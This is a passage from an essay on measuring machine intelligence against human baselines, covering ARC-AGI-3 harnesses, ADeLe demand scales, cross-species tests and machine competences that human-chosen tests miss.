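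The harness strongly affects the score. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning it could do, and never below 96.7% with the other. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for Sol. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings open to every customer but rejects a harness built for the test.

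That is a reasonable rule, but it does not follow from the comparison with humans. The people who took the test had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. A tester who wants to give machines "the same conditions" has to decide whether this means the same interface or a comparable memory.

The human reference also leaves open how to measure efficiency. With the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But its run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, far more than the human players, who cost about $13 a game plus $5 for each one they finished. The foundation chose to count actions because they show how much experience a player needs, which fits Chollet's definition of intelligence.

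ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, whereas the games in its test have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. The foundation says it warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, though some readers may suspect it of changing its standard afterwards. Its paper on the test also describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as "definitionally a moving target".

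In 2019, Chollet suggested that a program that solved ARC at human level would have a scope close to that of human thought, though he called this highly speculative. The results so far do not support this. They suggest that the scope of human thought is too large for any one test to cover, and that a program can succeed on a sample of it well before it succeeds on the rest.

The human baseline did, however, make it possible to test a definite prediction. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could win the games, and Astra's results contradicted this.

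### Measuring human-likeness on purpose

Chollet describes his goal as a "human-like" form of intelligence, by which he mainly means one with the same scope and starting knowledge as humans have. Ying and colleagues use the term more strictly. They call a system *human-level* if it is as accurate as people, and *human-like* only if it also matches people's errors, their uncertainty and the variation in their answers.

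Supporters of measuring human-likeness give several reasons for it. A program that makes the same mistakes as people can help psychologists understand how people think. Simulated people can stand in for real ones when researchers test a survey or a product. Users may also find it easier to work with a system whose behaviour they can predict from their own.

The strongest case concerns questions that have no independent right answer, such as whether a joke is funny or an action is acceptable. Existing tests usually give such questions a single official answer anyway. Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine tests and asked people to rate the possible answers from 0 to 100. One item was the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official label was "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness at 69 on average. On the test it came from,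 people agreed with the official labels only 45% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A model that answered as most people do would therefore lose marks on a test that supposedly measures social understanding. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing a model's answers with the whole range of human answers instead. Their data are limited to about ten ratings per question, all from paid online participants. Some of the disagreement may come from converting ratings on a scale into a single choice.

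This kind of test is meant to measure resemblance to humans, so the anthropocentrism objection applies only if somebody presents the result as a measure of intelligence in general. Ying and colleagues are careful not to do this, and say that copying human errors may be counterproductive in tasks such as proving theorems or predicting protein structures.

Some of the practical reasons for keeping human tasks as the reference are weaker than others. A model must be humanlike to simulate people, but it can be predictable without being humanlike, as a calculator is. On moral questions, matching the range of human answers shows only that a model reflects the opinions of the people sampled. A different population might answer differently, and a majority can be wrong.

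## Scales and weightings that include other species and machines

A tester who accepts that somebody must choose the weights can choose human tasks, or can leave the choice open and write it into the score. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has led several attempts to build AGI, did the second in 2010 with a measure he called *pragmatic general intelligence*. It has two sets of weights. The first, ν (nu), sets how much each environment μ counts. The second, γ (gamma), sets how much each goal g counts in that environment. If V(π, μ, g) is how well agent π achieves the goal over a suitable period, its score is

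Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) V(π, μ, g)

Goertzel does not fix ν and γ, so a score has meaning only relative to the ν and γ chosen.

This formula covers both Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which weights environments by simplicity, and measures based on human relevance. In Legg and Hutter's measure, each environment comes with its own reward, so we recover it by putting all of γ's weight on the goal of collecting that reward and setting ν(μ) to 2^(−K(μ)). For a human-referenced measure, we let ν reflect how often people find themselves in each environment, and γ how much they want each result. Another tester could choose ν to fit a coral reef and γ to fit the goals of an octopus.

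Separate weights for goals can change which agent ranks higher, even in one environment. Suppose that a chess program and a chess teacher each play against a child and are scored on winning and on giving her a close game. The program always wins but can't keep the game close, so it scores 1 and 0. The teacher scores 0.9 and 0.8. The program leads by 0.90 to 0.89 if winning has 90% of the weight, but the teacher leads by 0.85 to 0.50 if the goals count equally.

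The formula's main benefit is that critics can see the weights, change them and recalculate. It doesn't include a method for choosing them, and deciding what counts as a separate goal raises the same problem as dividing memory into three abilities.

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, calls intelligence an open-ended phenomenon that no single number or list of numbers can measure. Skill at achieving goals is one aspect we can quantify, and he names joy, growth and choice as others. On this view, the formula would leave something out even with a well-chosen ν and γ.

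### Environments that contain other agents

Under simplicity weighting, an agent rarely meets another agent, because a world with a capable rival usually takes a long program to describe. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues raised this complaint in *On More Realistic Environment Distributions for Defining, Evaluating and Developing Intelligence* (2011). Animals evolved among predators, prey, rivals and mates, and much of what we call intelligence helps them deal with one another.

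The researchers proposed a *Darwin-Wallace distribution*, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. Roughly, the process starts with a population of randomly generated agents in a shared world. Agents that do well there become more common and the others die out. After many generations, the survivors populate the test environments, and an environment gets more weight the more likely evolution is to produce the agents in it. A rigid program that did well in an empty world would now face opponents that could exploit its fixed behaviour.

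This weighting needs no human tasks or human opponents, but the designer still makes most of the decisions. Evolution needs a starting population, and generating one at random requires a reference machine. The designer must also decide how the shared world works, what lets an agent survive and how many generations to run. If food grows back everywhere, efficient foragers may take over, whereas if agents can eat only by robbing one another, the survivors may be good at fighting or deception. Evolution also doesn't always favour intelligence. Bacteria have thrived on Earth, and a weighting that counted organisms would give most of its weight to microbes.

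Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues conceded that their distribution left too many options open and that no computer could calculate it. As a practical substitute, they suggested a series of tests in which agents certified at one level populate the tests at the next. Somebody still has to certify the first group, and success against that group may not carry over to other agents. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses paper beats everyone who always chooses rock, but that doesn't show greater intelligence.

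### The same task for different species

*Universal psychometrics* is the attempt to measure humans, other animals, computers, and groups or combinations of them with the same instruments. Researchers describe a task by its demands, then find out which demands each subject can meet.

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) uses quantity comparison as an example that predates the theory. Trainers in the Florida Keys showed Talon, a bottlenose dolphin, two boards with different numbers of dots and rewarded him for choosing the board with fewer. A sea lion called Ana took a similar test in Valencia, and psychologists have compared quantity judgements in angelfish, bears, pigeons, salamanders and elephants. The task is easy for adult humans who are allowed to count, and a fairly simple program can do it perfectly.

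Subjects given the same task do not start equal. Hernández-Orallo notes that many animals pick the board with more peanuts or fish without any training, because their ancestors often faced that choice. Picking the board with fewer usually takes training, so two tasks that look almost identical to a programmer make quite different demands on an animal.

Hernández-Orallo wants a definition of difficulty that, unlike a pass rate, does not depend on any population. He defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it, including steps spent trying and checking candidates that fail. With logarithms to base 2, a search of about a thousand steps has a difficulty of 10, and one of about a million has a difficulty of 20. The definition applies to a whole task, not a single question, since anyone can memorise the answer to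 one question.

This is closer to a species-neutral scale than a human pass rate is. It also gives a reason to be careful with averages, because Hernández-Orallo argues that results on different tasks may not be comparable until we relate them to difficulty. But the tester has to decide how many errors are acceptable, and the number of steps depends on which operations count as basic for the machine. It is also hard to see how anyone would do the calculation for a task like translating English into Spanish.

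### Ayumu and the numerals

*Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes a memory task on which a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, outperformed university students. Five numerals appeared at scattered positions on a touch screen, and white squares then covered them. The player had to touch the squares in the numerical order of the hidden digits. When the numerals stayed visible for 0.65 seconds, Ayumu and the students were both right about 80% of the time. At 0.21 seconds, which leaves hardly any time to look around the screen, Ayumu stayed at about 80% while the students fell to about 40%.

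However, Ayumu had practised much more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found in 2009 that people who practised the task could match his accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported in *Do Young Chimpanzees Have Extraordinary Working Memory?* (2010) that two students substantially outperformed him after enough practice.

The later results undermine the claim that young chimpanzees have better memories of this kind than humans. Ayumu's performance is still impressive, given how badly untrained adults did at the same task. It is also unclear what equal conditions would have been. The students had less practice with the screen, but they had used numerals since early childhood, whereas Ayumu had to learn the order of the digits in a laboratory. One outstanding chimpanzee and a few trained people are too few to establish how the two species compare.

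The change in the human scores may be the most useful result for anyone building a common scale. If we had graded the task by how many people succeed, it would have looked very hard in 2007 and much easier after the students had practised, although the task was the same.

### How the ADeLe scales work

The most developed attempt to describe tasks by their demands is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing tests of language models. They rated every question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to "5+" (very high demand). Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes.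 A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

*Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint, and the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, lists the same numbers of questions, tasks and scales.

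Rating that many questions by hand would have been very expensive, so GPT-4o, a language model, rated them using written rubrics. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900, with three people rating each, and discussed any large disagreements. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the rubrics are clear, but weaker evidence that outsiders would read them the same way, because the raters belonged to the team that developed them.

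A system's *ability* on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, the researchers use only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured, so that a failure in arithmetic does not count as ignorance of chemistry. On knowledge of the natural sciences, Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 and an average score of 62% on the same questions. Copying the level-5 questions 500 times would lower the average below 40%, but the estimated ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate is calculated separately for each level.

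This improves on the weighted sum, in which repeating a question increases its weight, but it still involves some choices about weights. Using different level-5 questions could change the result, and so could the way the researchers fit the curve. They added an artificial point at level 20, where every model is assumed to fail, and gave it half the total weight in the fit. For a model that still succeeds often at level 5, the estimate must depend a good deal on that assumption.

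A system's abilities form a profile, which we can compare with the demands of a new question. If its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we should expect the system to fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that such comparisons also explain some contradictory claims about whether AI can reason, because the tests behind those claims demanded very different levels of the same abilities.

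### How well the levels predict success

Zhou and colleagues tested prediction by training a separate program for each of 15 language models. Each program received only the 19 numbers for a question and estimated whether the model would answer correctly. They compared these programs with two predictors that used the question's text: a language model fine-tuned for the task and a simpler program that used averaged word representations. The table gives the probability that each predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The averages give more weight to the stronger models.

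| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Averaged word representations | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels predict no better than the fine-tuned model. They predict better on new tasks, where a prediction is most useful. But the predictions lost more accuracy for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the score fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. This is worrying because most current systems reason that way. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a shortage of very hard questions, which is consistent with o1 answering 84% of the whole collection correctly.

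These results support the *order* of the levels much more than their exact values. The predictor was a random forest, a set of decision trees that split cases at thresholds, such as whether the logical demand is above 3. If we renumbered the levels from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 0, 1, 2, 10, 50, 900, the trees could make the same splits and predict equally well. Good predictions therefore can't confirm the researchers' stronger claim that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3.

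### Human populations behind the levels

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which reuses ADeLe, calls the ratings "absolute demand scales". They are absolute in one valuable sense, because a model's measured ability does not depend on which other models took the test. Many methods borrowed from human psychology lack this property, so their results change whenever companies release new models.

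But the levels do refer to a human population. Zhou and colleagues first matched the knowledge levels to stages of education, from elementary to graduate school. From the number of people who reach each stage, they estimated that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They then applied this rule of thumb to every scale so that a level would mean about the same on each.

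The rule makes scores on different scales comparable, but only by reference to what people find hard. A calculation that one person in 10,000 can do mentally would be at level 5 even if a pocket calculator did it instantly, while a task everyone does easily would be at level 1 even if no machine could do it. The time scale is also based on human performance, since it uses the logarithm of the minutes a fully competent person would need.

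The researchers did not set the levels by giving each question to thousands of people, and a level can be far from the actual rarity of the ability. In the Sally-Anne test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which by their rule would mean that one person in a thousand gets it right, but most five-year-olds do. The rating seems to reflect a judgement about how sophisticated the reasoning is, which may well be sensible, rather than a measure of rarity. A strict measure of rarity would also have a problem, because the levels would change with practice, as Ayumu's task shows.

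The world's population is also too small for the rule to work at the highest levels. About eight people alive could be expected to answer correctly at level 10, and fewer than one at level 11. Zhou and colleagues plan to add a second rubric for levels 5 to 10 and above.

ADeLe can't yet place any other species. It covers only text, so the researchers dropped seeing and hearing from their initial list of abilities, and their rubrics don't fully cover navigation. The curves for understanding other minds are based on only about 300 questions, and most of the tests made no demand on spatial reasoning. The ability list draws on research into animals as well as humans and machines, and it leaves out some standard human categories, such as working memory, that the researchers found uninformative about AI systems. A version with pictures, sounds and rewards could in principle include Talon and Ayumu,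 but someone would have to write rubrics with levels that make sense for a dolphin.

### Profiles and the decisions people make with them

With a profile, nobody has to choose weights until they need to rank two systems that are strong on different scales. This is an improvement for many purposes, because a hospital and a law firm can each compare the same profile with the demands of their own work instead of accepting a test designer's idea of what matters in general.

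Other researchers who favour profiles keep humans as the reference. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and compare AI systems' abilities with those of humans. The team includes Shane Legg, who devised the universal intelligence measure with Hutter.

Hernández-Orallo has moved in the other direction. In August 2026 he led an article in *Science*, "The next Turing tests". He and his co-authors believe that a focus on human-like intelligence still shapes the debate about AGI, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026). Europa Press' *El futuro de la IA* reports that they would compare diverse cognitive profiles instead of asking whether AI has reached the human level. They would also study how people's thinking changes when they work with AI, and whether society is better off after adopting a particular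 system. The last question explicitly depends on human interests, but a system could do well by that standard without resembling a human.

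## What human-chosen tests overlook in machines

Even a profile of abilities covers only those that somebody thought to measure. A test can miss a machine's ability by leaving out the tasks that would show it, or by presenting those tasks in a way that makes the machine fail for an unrelated reason.

### Predicting the next word-fragment

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next *token* (a word or word fragment), which people almost never do as a task in itself. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people and models directly on this task in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*.

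Sixty people played an online game for $30 an hour, guessing the next token in passages of ordinary web text. After each guess, they saw the right answer and moved on to the next token. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller, did better than every player. Practice hardly helped, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, were still right only 26% to 32% of the time.

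The players were at a disadvantage because they had not studied how the models' text is split into tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether it shrank because the filter removed awkward fragments or because it also removed many rare names, on which models do well.

A single best guess is also not quite what models learn to make. They learn to give a probability to each of about 50,000 possible tokens, which no person could write out. In a second experiment, 54 people instead saw two candidates for the next token, one real and one produced by a small model, and chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the real one. Such comparisons are enough in principle, because the probability *h(y)* that a person gives to the right token *y* follows from how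 likely the other tokens seem beside it:

h(y) = 1 ÷ (the sum of h(x)/h(y) over all tokens x, including y)

If there are only three possible tokens and a player thinks each wrong one is half as likely as the right one, the likelihoods relative to the right token add up to 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, so the player gives the right token a probability of one half. The researchers asked only about a sample of likely tokens and corrected for how they had chosen the sample.

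People again did worse than small models. This result is less certain than the first, because some players found the scoring hard to understand and people are generally poor at stating exact probabilities. An earlier estimate put people well ahead of GPT-3, but it relied on ratings of how human various sentences sounded and on a curve extended far beyond the data.

These models are now outdated, but the comparison is useful because they were weak. GPT-2, from 2019, wrote less coherently than people do, so a writing test would have ranked it below them. Yet a version of it beat them at predicting text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue a sentence, whereas a predictor needs to know all the plausible ways and how common each is.

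It is less clear how much intelligence a test of writing had missed. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that models may predict text better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that they may still plan badly. Knowing how often a surname turns up in news reports helps with prediction, but few people would call it intelligence. The experiments show that a machine can outperform people at a task that ordinary tests leave out. Any larger conclusion, including one about safety, depends on what the skill consists of.

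### Reading race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists commonly assume nobody can do. The researchers treated race as a social category, not a biological one.

Their three collections of chest X-rays came from about 209,000 patients. The researchers scored each network by the probability that it would rank a random member of a racial group above a random non-member, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Black patients, the networks scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the collection they were trained on, and between about 0.96 and 0.98 on the others. Networks trained on other kinds of image scored lower, for example 0.81 on mammograms.

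The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation. Body-mass index alone gave a score of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, made little difference. In most cases, a ninth of the image worked nearly as well as the whole image. Networks even did well on images filtered until the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were X-rays. The team never found out which features the networks were using.

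The main experiments did not test any radiologists, so the claim that experts cannot do this rests on what radiologists believe. People who studied thousands of labelled X-rays might improve, as students did with practice on Ayumu's memory task. The machine result was also weaker in one of the team's own checks. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, though a smaller training set might explain some of the fall. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, on 1,296 patients' X-rays, had reached only 0.66.

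*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes a similar attempt with ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex accurately but race less well, and their results carried over poorly to other institutions. They seemed to rely on known differences between the groups of patients, not on race itself. This shows that the ability is not common to all medical imaging, but it doesn't refute the X-ray result, because ultrasound and X-rays show different things.

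A test of how well a network diagnoses pneumonia would not reveal that it could also recognise race, but that ability could matter a great deal. Earlier research found that some systems for reading chest X-rays wrongly classified Black patients and women as healthy more often than white patients and men. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that such systems recognise race and use it. Their experiments don't establish this, because they trained their networks to recognise race, and a network trained only on diagnoses might never learn to. Still, the possibility partly answers the worry that abilities missing from a test must be trivial, because an ability nobody wants a machine to have can affect the people it is used on.

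### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for ideas that people did not already have.

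AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations and comparing them. At each step *t*, the researchers recorded the network's internal activity as a list of numbers, *z⁺* along the continuation it chose and *z⁻* along a worse one. They then looked for another list of numbers, *v*, that would separate the two:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The condition requires *v* to fit the chosen plan at least as well as the worse one throughout. The minimisation keeps *v* simple by pushing most entries towards zero. Each *v* is a candidate concept that nobody has to name in advance.

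To filter the candidate concepts, the researchers first took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and removed the concepts it could not learn, which were 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns in AlphaZero's games did not describe them consistently better than patterns in human games did.

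Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on 13 of the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
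| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, did no better on three and did worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop only to provoke a small pawn move, then retreats it to the square that one grandmaster had originally suggested. The pawn move weakens the defence around Black's king, which later lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. That trade breaks the usual rule against giving up a valuable piece for less valuable ones. The same grandmaster called an idea from another puzzle on the same concept useful but "not natural".

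The experiment was small and had no control group of grandmasters who studied other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have prompted the players to look for odd moves in general, although players of this standard do that anyway. They report a standard error of 0.12 for the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. This looks too small, since the numbers of concepts on which scores rose and fell imply an error of at least 0.3 across concepts. With an error that large, the gain would still be unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

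If the concepts are as new as they appear, they are the best of these examples of knowledge that people lacked, but a poor example of an ability that a human-chosen test fails to record. Chess is a human game, and AlphaZero's results showed how well it played years before anyone could describe its strength. The results did not show which ideas it was using.

### Failing for reasons foreign to people

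A test can also include the right task and still give a misleading result. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish a system's *performance* (how close its behaviour comes to some standard of success) from its *competence* (its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions). They think researchers readily suspect language models of performing well without competence, as a student who cheats does, but seldom consider that a model might be competent and still perform badly, as a very nervous student may.

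They call this neglect *auxiliary oversight*, the assumption that a model which fails a test must lack the competence being tested, when the cause could be an *auxiliary factor*, meaning anything else that makes it fail. Their main example is an experiment by Hu and Frank (2024) on whether language models are sensitive to grammar. One method is to show a model two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and ask which is better English. Another is to check which sentence the model gives a higher probability. Models often did better with the second method. Answering a question about sentences is a separate skill. A young child, for example, can speak grammatically without being able to say what is wrong with a sentence.

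Tests can also overlook what machines can do when people and machines take them under different conditions. In one study of sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, people did better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

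A model's test results also depend on how much computation it uses. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can repeat its internal processing as often as the tester allows. They gave it a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps and has to buy larger jars because the ____ were too big. The model ranked "jars" higher after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks" higher after more. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also depended heavily on how much it reasoned.

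However, people can use auxiliary factors to excuse almost any failure, so Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions. The factor must actually lower performance, and it must be conceptually separate from the competence being tested. A dispute about analogies shows that the second condition can be hard to apply. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 matched or beat people at puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" When Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models similar puzzles with a reordered alphabet, people did about as well as before, but the models did much worse.

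Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, which language models do badly unless they can run a program. If counting is separate from seeing an analogy, the models' failure does not show that they cannot reason by analogy. But finding the next letter is also part of solving these puzzles, and people managed it without a program. Both sides can be right about different questions. Giving a model help with counting tests whether it has grasped the relation between the strings, but anyone who plans to use the model without that help needs the lower score.

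### Unhuman methods and idealised humans

The second bias in this account is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the tendency to treat a machine's success as not genuine because it was achieved differently from how people do it. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with addition. A system that had memorised a huge table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not do a sum missing from the table. A network that had learned a general method would be competent, even if no person used that method.

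Researchers have trained small networks on *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues (2022) took one apart and found that it turns numbers into angles and combines them with formulas from trigonometry, such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

On a clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. A person might turn the hand of a clock to get this answer, but nobody adds hours by multiplying sines and cosines, as the network does. The network's method is still general, because it gives the right answer for sums that were not in its training data.

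In the same research, answers the network had memorised during training were an auxiliary factor. They interfered with its results on new sums even after the general method had formed, until further training removed the interference. Someone who tested the network before then would have underestimated it, and could have discovered the mistake only by examining its internal workings.

In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for defining a mental ability in human terms while also exaggerating how well humans do. Machines and animals then have to match an idealised person who never makes mistakes. On the tests that Ying and colleagues checked, for example, real people averaged under 70%, so a model that scored 75% would beat the human average but still fall short of this ideal.

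Language models learn from human text, and humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that we presumably have to start with human cognition when judging these models, but they object to treating the human version of an ability as a necessary condition for having it. They expect research into how the models work to replace some human categories with new ones that explain machines better. This middle course is reasonable and lets testers begin with human tasks, but it depends on methods for looking inside networks that are still immature.

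### Mitchell's methods for alien minds

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and one of the two researchers who changed the alphabet, proposes borrowing methods from the study of animals and babies. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 NeurIPS lecture, sets out principles for doing so. She published "Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models" in *AI Magazine* in 2026.

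One principle is to look for other explanations of a result and test them with control experiments. A classic case is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans knew when to stop tapping by reading tiny, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression. The human-chosen test missed this remarkable ability and made it seem that he could do arithmetic, which he could not.

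The controls themselves may need checking. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down, and nearly all reached for the helper. In 2012, other researchers suggested that the babies liked the way the climbing puppet bounced at the top. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. The original researchers disputed this explanation. In 2024, a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this back-and-forth.

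She also recommends varying the test questions and examining how a system gets its answers. Her group tried this with OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models on ConceptARC, a simpler relative of Chollet's puzzles. The group asked for the rule behind each puzzle as well as the finished grid. About 70% of the models' correct grids came with the intended rule, compared with about 90% of people's.

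This result does not necessarily mean that the models understood less. Some of their other rules did not fit the examples and were wrong, but others did fit and were just not what the designer had in mind. Such a rule is like the complicated formula that also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and it is a mistake only if there is some reason to prefer the intended rule. Without such a reason, marking the machine down would be mechanistic chauvinism. One possible reason is that the intended rule works in more cases. New puzzles on which the two rules give different grids would show whether the machine's rule breaks down or is merely different.

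Mitchell worries mostly that human tests overstate what machines can do. A machine may have seen the questions during training, or found a shortcut that no person would use. The anthropocentrism objection usually leads people to expect the opposite error, that machines will get too little credit. Both errors arise because a test designed for people relies on assumptions about how people get answers right and wrong. So we can't tell whether a machine's score is too low or too high just by showing that the test is anthropocentric.

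### The selection problem

In each of these cases, people could state the task and check the answer, even when they were bad at the task. They could check a predicted token against the original text, a predicted race against the patient's own report, and a chess win against the rules. Researchers can report an unfamiliar competence only if they can recognise it, so the known cases are a biased sample of whatever such competences exist.

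Many more competences arguably remain unseen, since these few projects are unlikely to have found everything. People had been using language models for some time before anyone measured them against humans at the task they were trained on, and the X-ray result contradicted something that radiologists had taken for granted. The searches were also narrow. Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts that a simple list of numbers can represent, and only for one concept behind each plan. They then discarded any concept that their weaker network failed to learn.

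The researchers say that some or many of their candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the 97.6% that they filtered out cannot serve as an estimate of what people are missing. Counting the cases found so far would not give an estimate either. An ecologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking 100, releasing them and netting another 100. If 10 of these have marks, the lake holds roughly 1,000. This assumes that the net can catch any fish. If some are small enough to slip through, even a thousand catches will not show how many there are. Similarly, published studies cannot show how many machine competences nobody can recognise, because those competences have no chance of appearing in them.

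The known cases therefore support the claim that machines have competences that a list of human tasks leaves out, but they don't show that any competence is beyond human recognition. In 2023, Schut and colleagues described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That is a fair description of the concepts they taught, but they had chosen those concepts because they were teachable. Neither their success with these concepts nor their rejection of other candidates shows whether everything in AlphaZero can be taught.

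Competence beyond human recognition is a coherent possibility, because a standard of success need not come from human interests. A sceptic might reply that to be competent is to meet some standard, and that a standard nobody can state is no standard at all. But an octopus's camouflage works if predators fail to see it, and it did so before there were people to notice. Engineers might one day let machines train other machines towards goals too complicated for anyone to follow, and the resulting systems could be very good at something that no person could identify. None of the experiments so far is evidence for this possibility.

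Researchers can rely less on human choice by writing a rule that generates tasks, as Legg and Veness did with their random programs, instead of devising each one. A computer can add up the rewards even in an environment that makes no sense to people. If a machine earned far more than others there, we would know that it was good at something before we knew what. Such a search could find competences that nobody would have thought to test, but only those that raise a score somebody has defined.

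## Measuring machines above the human range

Once a machine is better than people at a task, a tester may be able to see that it is better but not by how much. Three limits can cause this. A test has a ceiling on *tasks* if it contains only things people can do, because a machine that does all of them cannot score any higher. It has a ceiling on *units* if the score depends on human performance, such as the time people need, and nobody has ever done the task. It has a ceiling on *checking* if no person can tell whether the answer is right.

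A test can refer to humans without having any of these ceilings at the human level. In chess, for example, the rules decide who has won however well the players play. Another example, from Hernández-Orallo (2020), *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, is predicting which patients will develop brain cancer within five years. The predictions are checked against what later happens to the patients, so the test could show that a program was better than every doctor.

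In image recognition tests, people supply the correct answers. If they mislabel 5 pictures in 100, a faultless machine scores 95, while one that repeats their mistakes scores 100. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, makes the general point that an evaluator cannot verify performance much more precisely than its own margin of error allows.

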